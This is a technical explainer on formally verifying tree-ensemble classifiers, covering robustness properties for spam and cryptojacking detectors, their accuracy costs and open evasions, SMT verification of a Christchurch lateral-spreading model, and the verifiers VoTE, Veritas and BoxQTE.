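This insensitivity requirement applies only when the model confidently classifies an input as malicious. Chen and colleagues set the confidence threshold κ to 0.98, which corresponds to a score of about 3.89. If x2 is the low-cost feature, the small ensemble satisfies the property at any threshold, because x2 never changes the decision. If x1 is the low-cost feature, the ensemble fails at 0.98, because the input (8, 6) scores 4.5, above the threshold, and lowering x1 to 3 reduces the score to −1, which is benign. For spam accounts, the researchers let the attacker change any one low-cost feature, but not several together.

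The redundancy property covers changes to some combinations of features. The researchers sorted the eight low-cost features into four groups of two: the text lengths, the tweet counts, the link ratios and the mention ratios. A confident spam verdict must hold under any change within a single group, so an attacker must alter features in at least two groups to change it. Redundancy implies the high-confidence property, since a change to one feature stays within one group.

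The small-neighbourhood property deals with an attacker who makes slight changes to all features at once. It measures each change in units of the feature's standard deviation σi:

for all x and x′ with |xi − x′i| ≤ εσi for every i: |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ cε.

For spam accounts, ε was 0.1 and c was 50, so the score could change by up to 5, enough to lower a probability from 0.92 to 0.08. The small ensemble would fail even with this limit, because its score jumps by 5.5 at (4, 5).

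### Rules instead of trees

Chen and colleagues trained what they call a logic ensemble, a set of rules such as

x1 < 4 and x2 < 5 → −3.

A rule adds its value to the score if all its conditions hold, and adds nothing otherwise. Any tree ensemble can take this form, with one rule for each leaf.

Every input to a tree satisfies exactly one of these rules because the conditions on the two sides of a node share a threshold, but training a logic ensemble can move each condition separately. Tree 1 of the small ensemble corresponds to the rules "x1 ≤ 4 → −2" and "x1 > 4 → 1.5". If training moves the first threshold to 4.5 and leaves the second at 4, inputs with x1 between 4 and 4.5 satisfy both rules and get −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. A tree would need a third leaf to produce this third score. Every condition still tests a single feature, so the input space divides into cells with constant scores. The verifier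 is an integer linear program much like the one for sensitivity, with a yes/no variable for every condition and every rule.

### Turning a violating pair into a constraint

Cryptojacking websites secretly use their visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a classifier with two features: whether a site uses WebAssembly (a format for fast code in the browser) and how many web workers (background threads) it runs. An increase in web workers should never make the classifier treat a site as less suspicious.

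The first version of the classifier violates this property. The verifier finds two sites that use WebAssembly, one with a single worker and the other with three, and the site with one worker scores higher. The first site satisfies only the rule with value R1, and the second satisfies only the rule with value R2. This pair therefore gives the constraint R1 ≤ R2. After the model trains for one more pass through the data under this constraint, the verifier finds no violating pair.

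The usual training method, gradient descent, needs a function that changes smoothly, but a rule switches on or off. So during training, the researchers replace each comparison with a steep sigmoid and each "and" with a product. After every update, they move the rule values to the nearest ones that satisfy all the constraints collected so far. They then restore the exact rules, because the certificate has to apply to the model that will run.

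In the small ensemble, one constraint can repair many inputs. Suppose the ensemble must be stable in x2 with c = 1.5. The inputs (6, 3) and (6, 6) score 0.5 and 2.5, so they form a violating pair. Trees 1 and 3 contribute the same amount to both scores, so the constraint is that tree 2's values differ by at most 1.5. The values nearest to its current −1 and 1 that satisfy this are −0.75 and 0.75. With these, x2 moves the score by exactly 1.5 everywhere, and no cell changes class.

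One round of retraining is often not enough, since it also moves thresholds and can create new violations. In another of the paper's examples, changing the share of an account's tweets that contain links must not change the account's score by more than 1. Lowering this share from 0.9 to 0.223 changed the score of an account with 2,000 followers by 1.31. The retrained model still violated the property and needed more rounds.

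The full algorithm starts with one tree from XGBoost, repairs it, adds another tree and repairs the whole model again. It stops with a failure if the constraints contradict each other. The five properties above cannot contradict each other, because setting every rule value to zero satisfies all of them. However, satisfying the constraints may make the model less accurate.

### What the guarantees cost

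The spam-account dataset has 36,000 training accounts and 4,000 test accounts. The results include two monotonic models that Chen and colleagues trained with existing methods.

| Model | Spam accounts detected | Legitimate accounts flagged | Verified properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 87.0% | 2.3% | none |
| XGBoost with monotonic constraints | 86.7% | 2.7% | monotonicity |
| Linear model with non-negative weights | 70.1% | 2.4% | monotonicity, small neighbourhood |
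| Logic ensemble for monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% | monotonicity |
| Logic ensemble for stability | 86.0% | 2.1% | stability |
| Logic ensemble for high confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% | high confidence, stability |
| Logic ensemble for redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% | redundancy, high confidence, stability |
| Logic ensemble for small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% | small neighbourhood, stability |
| Logic ensemble for all five | 81.6% | 2.4% | all five |

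Satisfying all five properties lowers the true positive rate, the share of spam accounts detected, by 5.4 percentage points compared with ordinary XGBoost. The share of spam accounts missed rises from 13.0 to 18.4 percent, an increase of about two fifths. The false positive rate rises by 0.1 points. Some of the drop in detection may be due to model size, as the five-property model has six rounds of boosting and the XGBoost model has ten.

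For monotonicity alone, XGBoost's built-in constraint did better than the logic ensemble on both error rates, and it also did better on the spam-link data. The training loop is therefore worth using only for properties that XGBoost can't enforce. Tightening the stability limit from 8 to 2 also reduced detection from 86.0 to 83.3 percent.

The researchers also trained neural networks on local versions of the properties. Attacks found violating pairs for most of these networks, including all of those for spam links. Where the attacks found none, the result is "unknown".

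Training took much longer than with XGBoost, which needed about a minute. The median training time was 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links. Chen and colleagues don't list verification times separately, but they identify the solver's search for violating pairs as the bottleneck. To shorten the search, they left some features out of the early rounds, so those trees satisfied the corresponding properties automatically.

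The cryptojacking dataset has 4,000 websites and seven features. A model trained to satisfy four properties (all but redundancy) detected every malicious site in the test set, as XGBoost did, but flagged 3.2 percent of the harmless sites, compared with 0.3 percent for XGBoost. The high-confidence property holds trivially because no site can reach its threshold of 0.98. The stability property limits the change in score to 0.1 for each of the seven features, so no two sites can differ by more than 0.7. Since the model assigns sites to both classes, its lowest score is below 0 and its highest must be below 0.7, which is a sigmoid probability of about 0.67.

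### Monotonic constraints in current libraries

Monotonicity is now the easiest of the five properties for developers to get. In XGBoost, they set a parameter for each feature to 1 for an increasing constraint, −1 for a decreasing one, or 0 for none. When a tree splits on a feature with an increasing constraint, the algorithm keeps the output values on the lower side from exceeding those on the upper side, and passes these bounds down to later splits. LightGBM has a similar parameter, and scikit-learn 1.4 extended support from one type of boosting to single trees, random forests and its other tree models.

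Each tree then satisfies the constraint by itself, so their sum does too. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses this to verify an ensemble one tree at a time, which avoids encoding two copies of the whole model. The test is sound but incomplete. If one tree falls by 0.5 at a threshold where another rises by 2, the first tree fails the test even though their sum still rises.

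XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* warns that the library's faster tree-building methods may produce unnecessarily shallow trees under these constraints, because the methods consider only a limited number of thresholds and the constraints may rule out all of them. Considering more thresholds reduces the problem. Since version 3.4.0, XGBoost has also supported the constraints for trees whose leaves hold several outputs.

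The loss of accuracy is often small. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) compared models with and without monotonicity constraints on five credit datasets, using three boosting libraries. The constraints lowered AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays, by between almost nothing and 2.9 percent. The loss was typically below 0.2 percent on large datasets and highest on smaller datasets with many constrained features.

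### Evasions that the properties leave open

Each property compares two lists of feature values, but a single action by a spammer can change many features. For example, posting several hundred harmless tweets without links or mentions raises both tweet counts and lowers the link and mention ratios. This takes little effort, but it changes three of the four low-cost groups at once, so neither redundancy nor the high-confidence property covers it. Monotonicity allows the score to fall when the link ratios fall. Stability allows the score to change by up to 8 for each of the six features, which is hardly a limit.

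The number of accounts followed has a similar problem. Monotonicity guarantees that following more accounts never lowers the score if all other features stay the same. But following more accounts also raises another feature, the ratio of accounts followed to followers, and Chen and colleagues did not require the score to be monotonic in that ratio. A spammer could therefore follow more accounts and get a lower score without violating the property.

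Malware detection offers evidence that this matters in practice. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) uses 40 features that an attacker without the source code can hardly lower, such as the number of imported functions. Each model was tested with eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples it had detected. No attack evaded monotonic boosted trees with these features. With EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, the monotonic trees detected only 73.5 percent of the samples under every attack, slightly fewer than the 75.0 percent for ordinary boosted trees. EMBER includes the shares of different bytes in a program's readable text, and an attacker can lower one share by adding text that contains other bytes. The harmless tweets lower the link ratios in the same way. A count of tweets with links would be a safer feature, because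 extra tweets can't lower it.

Even with suitable features, enforcing the guarantee can greatly reduce a model's AUC. On the 40 selected features, the monotonic trees had an AUC of 76.2 percent, compared with 92.3 percent for ordinary boosted trees. The ordinary trees also resisted the eight attacks on 99.0 percent of the samples, so they look like the better choice if those attacks are representative. However, they have no guarantee against other attacks, whereas the monotonic trees resist every attack that only raises feature values.

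A developer can also misjudge which features are hard for an attacker to fake. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, kept digital signatures as a feature, reasoning that malware authors would struggle to get a trusted one. Microsoft later described malware families whose authors had obtained trusted signatures, in many cases by impersonating real businesses. Microsoft's own monotonic models, first deployed in late 2018, ignore signatures and other signs that a file is harmless. They detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, so Microsoft runs both and combines the results.

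Attackers may also do the opposite of what the property assumes. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compares monotonic classifiers with models trained against both insertions and deletions. The monotonic classifiers had higher verified accuracy against insertions, but the other models were more robust when attackers could make any change.

None of the five properties refers to the true class, so they make wrong decisions as hard to change as right ones. If the five-property model wrongly flags a legitimate account, monotonicity forces it to flag every newer account that is otherwise identical. If the model gives the legitimate account a spam probability of at least 0.98, the owner can't clear it by changing any single low-cost feature.

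## Verifying a ground-failure model over a bounded domain

In some fields, experts know the right decision for a whole region of the input space, whereas the spam detector's properties only compare two inputs and don't specify which decision is right. A verifier can use this expert knowledge to check whether a model makes the right decision throughout the region. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Krishna Kumar checks models that predict lateral spreading in this way. Lateral spreading is a permanent sideways movement of the ground towards a free face (an exposed slope such as a river bank). It happens when earthquake shaking makes wet soil behave like a liquid, and it damages buried pipes, bridge foundations and buildings.

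The models learn from 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, which had a strong earthquake in 2011. A site belongs to class 1 if remote sensing showed that the ground had moved more than 0.3 m, which was the case for 42 percent of the sites. The models use four features, and the domain sets a range for each:

| Feature | Domain |
|---|---|
| Groundwater depth | 0.37 to 6.05 m |
| Distance to the nearest free face | 0 to 3.29 km |
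| Slope of the ground | 0 to 10.5% |
| Peak ground acceleration (PGA), the strength of the shaking | 0.33 to 0.57 g |

These ranges follow the observed values and leave out only two of the sites. An earlier XGBoost model trained on the same data was about 84 percent accurate, but in some regions its predicted risk fell as the shaking got stronger. Kumar wrote four specifications that a physically sensible model should satisfy:

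- **A:** If the groundwater is deeper than 5 m, the model predicts no spreading.
- **B:** If only the PGA increases, the score never falls.
- **C:** If the free face is more than 2.5 km away and the PGA is below 0.35 g, the model predicts no spreading.
- **D:** The same as C, but only for ground with a slope below 0.1 percent.

The limits come from field evidence. Liquefied soil rarely affects the surface when the groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 m, so 5 m is a cautious limit. No recorded spreading in Christchurch reached 2.5 km from a free face, and the lowest PGA at a site with confirmed spreading was 0.37 g. Any model that satisfies C also satisfies D. C applies to only about 2 percent of the domain by volume and to four training sites, and D to only about 0.02 percent and one site.

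Specification B is the monotonicity property from the previous section, so a developer can enforce it during training with a monotonic constraint. This constraint can't enforce the other three specifications, because it controls whether the score rises or falls with a feature but not how high the score is at a given feature value.

### From trees to a formula

An SMT solver needs the model as a formula. Each node of a tree becomes an if-then-else expression, and a node lower in the tree becomes an expression inside the one above it. Kumar illustrates this with two small trees:

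T1 = if groundwater < 2.5 then (if PGA < 0.42 then 0.3 else 0.5) else (if PGA < 0.42 then −0.1 else 0.05)

T2 = if distance < 1 then 0.2 else −0.3

The score is the sum of these expressions, plus a constant that XGBoost stores separately from the trees. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, write the same branching with "and" and "or", so that either the node's comparison holds and the left branch applies, or it fails and the right branch applies.

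To check specification A, one gives the solver its negation. The specification requires a score of at most 0 for every input with groundwater deeper than 5 m. The negation is that some input in the domain satisfies

groundwater > 5 and T1 + T2 > 0.

Groundwater deeper than 5 m rules out the first half of T1, so T1 is either −0.1 or 0.05. With a PGA of 0.45 and a distance of 0.5 km, the sum is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. The solver therefore returns "sat", meaning the model violates the specification, and gives such an input as a counterexample. If T2's higher value were −0.1 instead of 0.2, the sum would be at most −0.05. The solver would then return "unsat", which proves the specification for every input in the domain.

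The full XGBoost model has 100 trees of depth up to 5, with 2,380 leaves in total. Its formula contains only comparisons with fixed thresholds and sums of constants, so the solver (Z3) always reaches an answer given enough time. Kumar ran every counterexample through the original model to confirm that the formula gave the same score.

### What the solver found

Kumar also checked explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up one function for each feature and one for each pair of features, or for only some of the pairs. These functions change only in steps, so the same encoding works.

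| Model | Test accuracy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no constraints | 82.5% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| XGBoost, monotonic in three features | 69.3% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
| EBM, no constraints | 80.1% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| EBM, monotonic in PGA | 70.5% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
| EBM, monotonic in all four features | 67.2% | violated | proved | proved | proved |

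For the unconstrained XGBoost model, the solver found each violation within a second. A solver stops at the first violation it finds, which may not be the worst. Its counterexample to A looks marginal, with groundwater at 5.001 m and a spreading probability of 52 percent, but Kumar also describes an input with groundwater at 5.65 m for which the model gives a probability of 91 percent. SHAP, a common method for dividing a prediction among the features, ranks groundwater depth as the least important of the four for this input. An engineer who read only the SHAP explanation would see a nearby free face, strong shaking and a steep slope, and would probably find the prediction reasonable.

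The monotonic XGBoost model satisfies B. Checking its trees one at a time took 0.6 seconds, while comparing two copies of the whole model took 480 seconds. The slowest query took 1,331 seconds and showed that the unconstrained EBM violates C. That model's formula has about 26,000 nodes.

The fully constrained EBM comes closest to satisfying all four specifications. Its counterexample to A is a site 3 m from a free face with groundwater at 5.003 m, where the model predicts a probability of 50.3 percent. The score falls as the groundwater gets deeper, as the constraint requires, but at 5 m it has not yet fallen far enough to satisfy A.

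### The loss of accuracy

The constraints lower XGBoost's accuracy by 13.2 percentage points and the EBM's by 12.9. Since 58 percent of the sites had no spreading, a model that always predicts "no spreading" would be about 58 percent accurate and would satisfy all four specifications. The fully constrained EBM is only about 9 points more accurate.

Kumar attributes the violations to regions with few training sites. This fits C and D but is less convincing for B. Constraining PGA alone lowered the EBM's accuracy by 9.6 points, or about 140 of the 1,459 test sites. If the predicted risk fell with stronger shaking only where data are scarce, correcting this should change few test predictions. The Christchurch data may well contain a real pattern of lower risk at stronger shaking. All the sites come from one earthquake, so PGA partly reflects where a site is, and a model may use it as a proxy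 for local soil conditions. Kumar did not test this explanation.

A developer could enforce A, C and D more easily by capping the score at 0 wherever those specifications require "no spreading". Kumar mentions capping as a possible extension. If the model is already monotonic in PGA, the caps would not violate B. The cap for A applies equally at every PGA, and the cap for C lowers scores only at the bottom of the PGA range. The monotonic XGBoost model would then satisfy all four specifications. The cap for C would not make any training prediction worse, because none of the four training sites in that region had spreading.

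Kumar trained 33 models and concludes that none combines an accuracy above 80 percent with full compliance. For this comparison, he measured compliance with B only, on 120 sampled site profiles per model. The comparison shows how much enforcing monotonicity reduces accuracy, but not how much enforcing A, C or D alone would reduce it.

### A violation between grid points

To compare the solver with ordinary testing, Kumar evaluated the unconstrained XGBoost model on regular grids. The finest had 200 values per feature, or 1.6 billion inputs. The test took 184 seconds and found no violation of C, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds.

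The violations lie in a narrow region of the domain where the distance is between 2.500 and 2.505 km and the slope is below 0.05 percent. The region is 5 m wide, but the grid's distances are about 16.5 m apart. The two nearest are 2.496 and 2.513 km, so none of the grid's 1.6 billion inputs fall inside the region.

A regular grid is an especially poor test here because all its inputs share the same 200 distances, whereas random inputs would all have different distances. About 600 of every billion random inputs would fall inside the sliver if it extends over all groundwater depths and every PGA below 0.35 g, and fewer would if it is smaller.

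Testing one input from every cell would be as conclusive as a proof. The model has 2,280 comparisons, which can divide the four features into at most 571^4 cells, or about 10^11. Testing that many would take around three and a half hours at the speed of the grid test.

### What carries over to robustness

None of the four specifications is about adversarial robustness, since they involve neither an attacker nor a perturbation budget. Verifying global robustness uses the same encoding of the trees, limits on the features and meanings of "sat" and "unsat". Only the negated property changes, so the solver looks for a violating pair of inputs instead of a single input.

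The short solving times for specifications A, C and D are a poor guide to how long a global robustness check would take. Each of them concerns a single input, so the solver needs only one copy of the model, whereas global robustness compares two inputs. The 480 seconds for the two-copy check of B are a better guide, though even that model has only four features. Monotonicity can be checked one tree at a time, but robustness can't, because the output of any useful tree jumps at its own thresholds, and whether the decision changes there depends on the other trees.

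### How the domain shapes the claim

A proof holds only for the domain in the formula, and a small change to the domain can change the claim considerably. Suppose someone certifies the small ensemble only for x1 from 5 to 10. Every input there belongs to class 1, so if x and x′ must both lie in this domain, plain global robustness holds for any ε.

An attacker might not respect this limit. If x must have x1 between 5 and 10 but x′ can be anywhere in the square, the claim holds only for ε below 1. With ε = 1, the attacker can move (5, 3) to (4, 3), which belongs to class 0. A certificate should therefore state two domains, one for the original input and one for the changed input. The difference would also matter in Christchurch, where a site with a recorded PGA of 0.34 g is inside the domain but could have a true PGA of 0.32 g, which is outside, if the measurement is off by 0.02 g.

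Moving a feature further past its outermost threshold doesn't change a tree ensemble's score. In the small ensemble, (50, 3) reaches the same leaves as (10, 3). If all of a model's thresholds lie inside the domain, a proof of robustness therefore extends to inputs beyond it. VoTE lets the user set infinite limits, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe.

The extended proof doesn't improve the predictions. If the lateral-spreading model has no PGA threshold above 0.57 g, it will give a site shaken at 0.9 g the same score as one shaken at 0.57 g, although the danger is much greater. Kumar limits his guarantees to the stated domain.

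### What a complete verdict leaves open

A model can satisfy all four specifications and still make wrong predictions, as the model that always predicts "no spreading" does. The proof also doesn't depend on the labels. A site that moved 0.29 m counts as "no spreading" and one that moved 0.31 m counts as "spreading", so errors in the remote-sensing data may have put some sites in the wrong class. A model can learn these wrong labels and still satisfy every specification.

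The usefulness of a proof also depends on the specification. The limits of 2.5 km and 0.35 g come from one earthquake in one city, so engineers elsewhere would have to set their own. The list may also be incomplete, since none of the four specifications requires the risk to rise with the slope. A model could satisfy all four and still predict a lower risk for steep ground than for gently sloping ground.

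A preprocessing error can make the model's four inputs wrong. Suppose a program supplies the distance in metres instead of kilometres. A site 40 m from a river bank then has an input of 40, so the model treats it as 40 km away, like the most distant sites in the data. The proof still holds, but the prediction for this site may be dangerously wrong.

A counterexample may also describe a site that can't exist, because the domain is a box and real sites fill only part of it. Someone who knows the area would have to judge whether a site 3 m from a free face can have groundwater 5 m down. Devos and colleagues let users add background knowledge to the formula to exclude impossible inputs. For example, if several yes/no features represent one category, exactly one of them must be on. Without such rules, the solver can combine leaves that no real input reaches together, and the resulting scores may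 be far too high. But a mistaken rule can exclude a site that does exist and so hide a real violation.

The verifier itself may have bugs. *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models* compared SILVA and VoTE and found that they reported different robustness figures, which led to the discovery of bugs in both. A counterexample can be confirmed by running the model on it, but there is no such simple check for an "unsat" result, so a second, independently written verifier is a sensible precaution.

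### Splitting a problem that takes too long

A solver that runs out of time usually returns "unknown". Devos and colleagues avoid this by splitting the domain in two whenever the solver reaches its time limit. They split at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable, remove those leaves, and run the solver on each half. If a half still takes too long, they split it again.

One can stop this process at any time and keep the results so far. A "sat" result in any part disproves the property for the whole domain, while an "unsat" result proves it only for that part. The unsolved parts show where verification is difficult, and an expert may exclude some of them as physically impossible.

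For robustness, checking each part separately can miss failures, because the two inputs may lie in different parts. If one splits the small ensemble's domain at x1 = 4 and keeps both inputs in the same part, each part passes for any ε, since each contains only one class. The whole ensemble still fails, because (4, 3) and (4.5, 3) lie on opposite sides of the split. To make the separate checks cover every pair of inputs, one can split the domain of the original input and let the changed input range over the whole domain.

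### VoTE's refinement of the input space

VoTE originally listed every box of inputs with a constant output, and this list can become very long. For random forests of depth 10 that recognise handwritten digits, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani could list all the boxes for up to four trees, but stopped the run with five trees after 72 hours. In the vehicle-collision study, which has six features, checking robustness around the test samples took 42 minutes for a forest of 25 trees with depth up to 20. After they retrained this forest with noisy data, the check took almost 15 hours, probably because the new trees had longer branches.

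The same researchers reduce this work in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* by starting with large boxes and splitting them only when necessary. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) formalizes the algorithm. For each box, VoTE computes a range that contains all possible scores, and a property checker returns "pass", "fail" or "unsure". If the result is "unsure", VoTE uses the next tree to split the box.

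Suppose that every input of the small ensemble with x1 above 3 should belong to class 1. For this whole region, adding up the smallest and largest leaf values gives a range from −3 to 4.5, so the answer is "unsure". Tree 1 splits the region at x1 = 4:

- For x1 above 4, tree 1 gives 1.5. The other two trees add between −1 and 3, so the score is at least 0.5 and the box passes. VoTE doesn't need to split it any further.
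- For x1 above 3 and at most 4, tree 1 gives −2. The range is −3 to 1, and the answer is still "unsure".

Tree 2 then splits the second box at x2 = 5. Where x2 is at most 5, the first two trees add up to −3 and tree 3 adds at most 2, so the score is at most −1 and the box fails. VoTE has found a violation without checking every cell. Stopping the run after the first split would still have given a proof for x1 above 4.

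The gain depends on how tight the ranges are. In the original study, checking that all predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1 took a fraction of a second for random forests, because the sums of the smallest and largest leaf values gave tight enough bounds. These bounds were too loose for boosted models, so VoTE had to list the boxes, which took up to two and a half hours for the vehicle-collision models and was not feasible for the digit models.

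### Veritas and its two bounds

Veritas, from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, verifies a model by searching for the highest possible score, or for the largest difference between the scores of two inputs. It builds a solution by choosing one leaf from each tree. For each partial solution, it adds the values of the leaves chosen so far to the highest value that each remaining tree could still contribute, and it always extends the partial solution with the highest total. That total is an upper bound, because no partial solution can lead to a score above it.

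Such a search may take a long time to complete its first solution. Veritas therefore also runs a version that gives less weight to the remaining trees, which favours nearly complete choices. This version quickly finds real inputs, and the score of any real input is a lower bound on the maximum. The two bounds move towards each other and meet if the search finishes.

The small ensemble shows how bounds can be enough before they meet. Suppose that an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5, and the owner wants to limit how far this can raise the score. The highest score minus the lowest gives an upper bound of 4.5 − (−3) = 7.5. Moving (4, 5) to (4.4, 5.4) raises the score from −3 to 2.5, which gives a lower bound of 5.5. If the search stops here, the result depends on the owner's limit:

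| Limit on the rise in score | Result with bounds of 5.5 and 7.5 |
|---|---|
| 8 | proved, because the rise can't exceed 7.5 |
| 5 | violated, because a real pair has a rise of 5.5 |
| 6 | still open |

One more step, splitting the original inputs at x1 = 4, proves that the limit of 6 holds. If the original input has x1 at most 4, the changed input has x1 at most 4.5. Tree 3 then gives 0 for both, so the rise is at most 3.5 from tree 1 and 2 from tree 2, or 5.5 in total. If the original input has x1 above 4, tree 1 already gives its highest value, and the other two trees can add at most 4. The upper bound therefore falls to 5.5.

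*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* tests Veritas on 2,160 random problems for each of four datasets, with ensembles of 25 to 500 trees and a 30-second limit per problem. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as Chen and colleagues' approximate method. The gap between its lower and upper bounds was at most half the upper bound in more than 95 percent of cases on three of the datasets and in 69 percent on the fourth, Higgs.

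A gap of this size leaves the exact maximum uncertain, but it is often small enough to determine whether any input in the region belongs to class 1. If the upper bound is positive and the gap is less than half of it, the lower bound is also positive, so at least one input must belong to class 1. If the upper bound is negative, none does. The answer is uncertain only if the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive.

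In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues later used Veritas to check whether a tree ensemble can ever lead the system it controls into an unsafe state. Their examples include a robot that must not drive into a wall and a logistics problem from Airbus. Veritas was much faster than Z3 and the MILP solver Gurobi on all but the smallest problems.

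The version that Jain and colleagues used accepts only separate lower and upper limits for each feature. A local robustness check under L∞ fits this form because the inputs within ε of a fixed point form a box. A global check does not fit, because it needs conditions that link two unknown inputs. To express a condition that links several features, Jain and colleagues add trees that heavily penalise every input that violates the condition. For whole-number features, this can take one extra tree for each forbidden combination of values, so it is practical only when a condition involves few features.

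Many verifiers compare only two classes at a time. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* shows that doing this naively can give incorrect results for models with more than two classes. For example, if a verifier finds an input where class 3 scores higher than class 1, the model may still choose class 2. To prove that an attacker can reach class 3, the verifier has to find an input where class 3 scores higher than every other class.

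## Measuring how much of the input space is not robust

A verifier that searches for a violating pair stops at the first one, so its answer is the same whether violations are rare or common. Zhao and colleagues checked whether changing only a person's age could change the decisions of two XGBoost models, one for credit risk and one for bank marketing. Both models failed this fairness check, but the failure affected 0.04 percent of the input space in the credit model and 8.2 percent in the bank model.

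Two recent tools measure the extent of violations in tree ensembles. BoxQTE, by Zhao and colleagues, measures volume, and XCount, by Naik and colleagues, counts cells. The two can give very different figures for the same model.

### The denominator decides the figure

In the small ensemble with ε = 0.5 under L∞, the non-robust inputs form the strip around x1 = 4, from 3.5 to 4.5. The strip has an area of 10, and the whole square has an area of 100. It takes 2.5 units from each of the four cells that border the line. The same strip gives several different percentages:

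| What is counted | Non-robust | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, all inputs | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Area, inputs with absolute score above 2 | 5 | 65 | 7.7% |
| Area, inputs with absolute score above 3 | 0 | 15 | 0% |
| Cells that contain a non-robust input | 4 | 6 | 67% |

An absolute score above 2 corresponds to a confidence above 0.88. This condition removes the cells with scores −1 and 0.5, which leaves 65 units of area. Only two of the remaining cells border the line, so the non-robust area falls to 5 units. Someone who wants a better figure can raise the threshold until the non-robust share reaches zero, without changing the model.

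The share of cells is much higher because a cell counts in full even if only a narrow edge of it is non-robust. This share also depends on how finely the trees divide the space. If a fourth tree tested x1 at 9 and changed the score only slightly, there would be eight cells and the share would fall to 50 percent, while the non-robust area would stay the same. The share of area depends on the domain. If x1 could go up to 20, the strip would make up 5 percent of the domain.

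### How BoxQTE finds non-robust regions

BoxQTE measures robustness as the share of inputs with confidence above κ whose decision stays the same under every change within ε. For the small ensemble, this share is 60/65, or 92.3 percent, among inputs with an absolute score above 2.

BoxQTE gives an SMT solver two copies of the ensemble, as in an ordinary global check. Variables in the formula record which leaf each input reaches in every tree, so a solution identifies two boxes as well as two inputs. BoxQTE widens the second box by ε on every side and takes its overlap with the first. Every input in the overlap can reach the second box, where the decision is different, by changing each feature by at most ε.

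Suppose the solver returns one input in the cell with score −3 and another in the cell with score 0.5. The second cell has x1 from 4 to 7 and x2 from 0 to 5. After widening, it extends from 3.5 to 7.5 in x1 and up to 5.5 in x2. It now overlaps the first cell where x1 is between 3.5 and 4, so this single solution gives a whole region of violations, with area 2.5.

The first cell also has a diagonal neighbour with score 2.5, where x1 is between 4 and 7 and x2 is above 5. Widening this neighbour gives an overlap of 0.25 units, which lies inside the region just found. BoxQTE takes the union of the overlaps, so it does not count this corner twice. It also adds constraints that stop the solver from returning boxes whose overlap lies entirely inside a region it has already found.

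Once the solver finds no more partners for a box, BoxQTE knows exactly how much of that box is non-robust. It can then give bounds on the final result. Let V be the volume of the domain and L the volume of the boxes found so far with confidence of at most κ. Let C be the volume of the confident boxes it has finished, and B the non-robust volume inside them. Then

(C − B)/(V − L) ≤ robust share ≤ (V − L − B)/(V − L).

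The lower bound treats all unfinished volume as non-robust, and the upper bound treats all of it as robust. The gap between them is 1 − C/(V − L), so it shrinks whenever BoxQTE finishes a confident box or finds one that the threshold excludes. For the small ensemble and an absolute score above 2, a run could go like this:

| Step | L | C | B | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
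| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Finish the cell with score −3 | 0 | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5% | 97.5% |
| Find the two low-confidence cells | 35 | 20 | 2.5 | 26.9% | 96.2% |
| Finish the cell with score 2.5 next to the line | 35 | 35 | 5 | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| Finish both cells with x1 > 7 | 35 | 65 | 5 | 92.3% | 92.3% |

An early result can be enough to reject the model. If the owner requires 98 percent of the confident inputs to be robust, the first finished cell shows that the model fails.

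BoxQTE processes the largest boxes first because they close the gap fastest. In one long run, the gap was 0.014 after 250 seconds, compared with 0.605 when the tool processed the boxes in no particular order. The total running time hardly changed, so the ordering mainly helps users who stop early.

### BoxQTE's results and limits

Zhao and colleagues trained XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 3 on five public datasets. For robustness, they let each numerical feature change by up to 10 percent of its range and kept categorical features fixed. BoxQTE ran up to 17 tasks in parallel with a limit of 600 seconds, and finished every robustness run:

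| Dataset | No confidence threshold | κ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 89 s | 46 s |
| Bank (marketing) | 137 s | 54 s |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 40 s | 26 s |
| German Credit (credit risk) | 83 s | 18 s |
| LSAC (bar exam) | 541 s | 501 s |

These are ten of the 40 runs in the two main comparisons. The other 30 concern fairness, where a sensitive attribute such as race may change to any value. BoxQTE finished those too, in times ranging from under a tenth of a second to just over nine minutes.

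No other tool measured such shares for tree ensembles, so Zhao and colleagues built a baseline, CegarQuant, from ideas used for neural networks. It uses a solver to check whether a region contains any violation. If there is none, CegarQuant counts the region as robust; otherwise, it splits the region in two and checks each half. None of its three versions finished any robustness run that had no threshold, and their final gaps ranged from 0.18 to 0.99.

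Part of these gaps may be volume where the model is not robust. CegarQuant gives only a lower bound on the robust share, so any non-robust volume stays in the gap however long the tool runs. Its best result on COMPAS left a gap of 0.18, so at most 18 percent of the domain is non-robust at this tolerance. For BoxQTE, Zhao and colleagues list times and gaps for the robustness runs but not the robust shares, so the results show that the tool works but not how robust the five models are.

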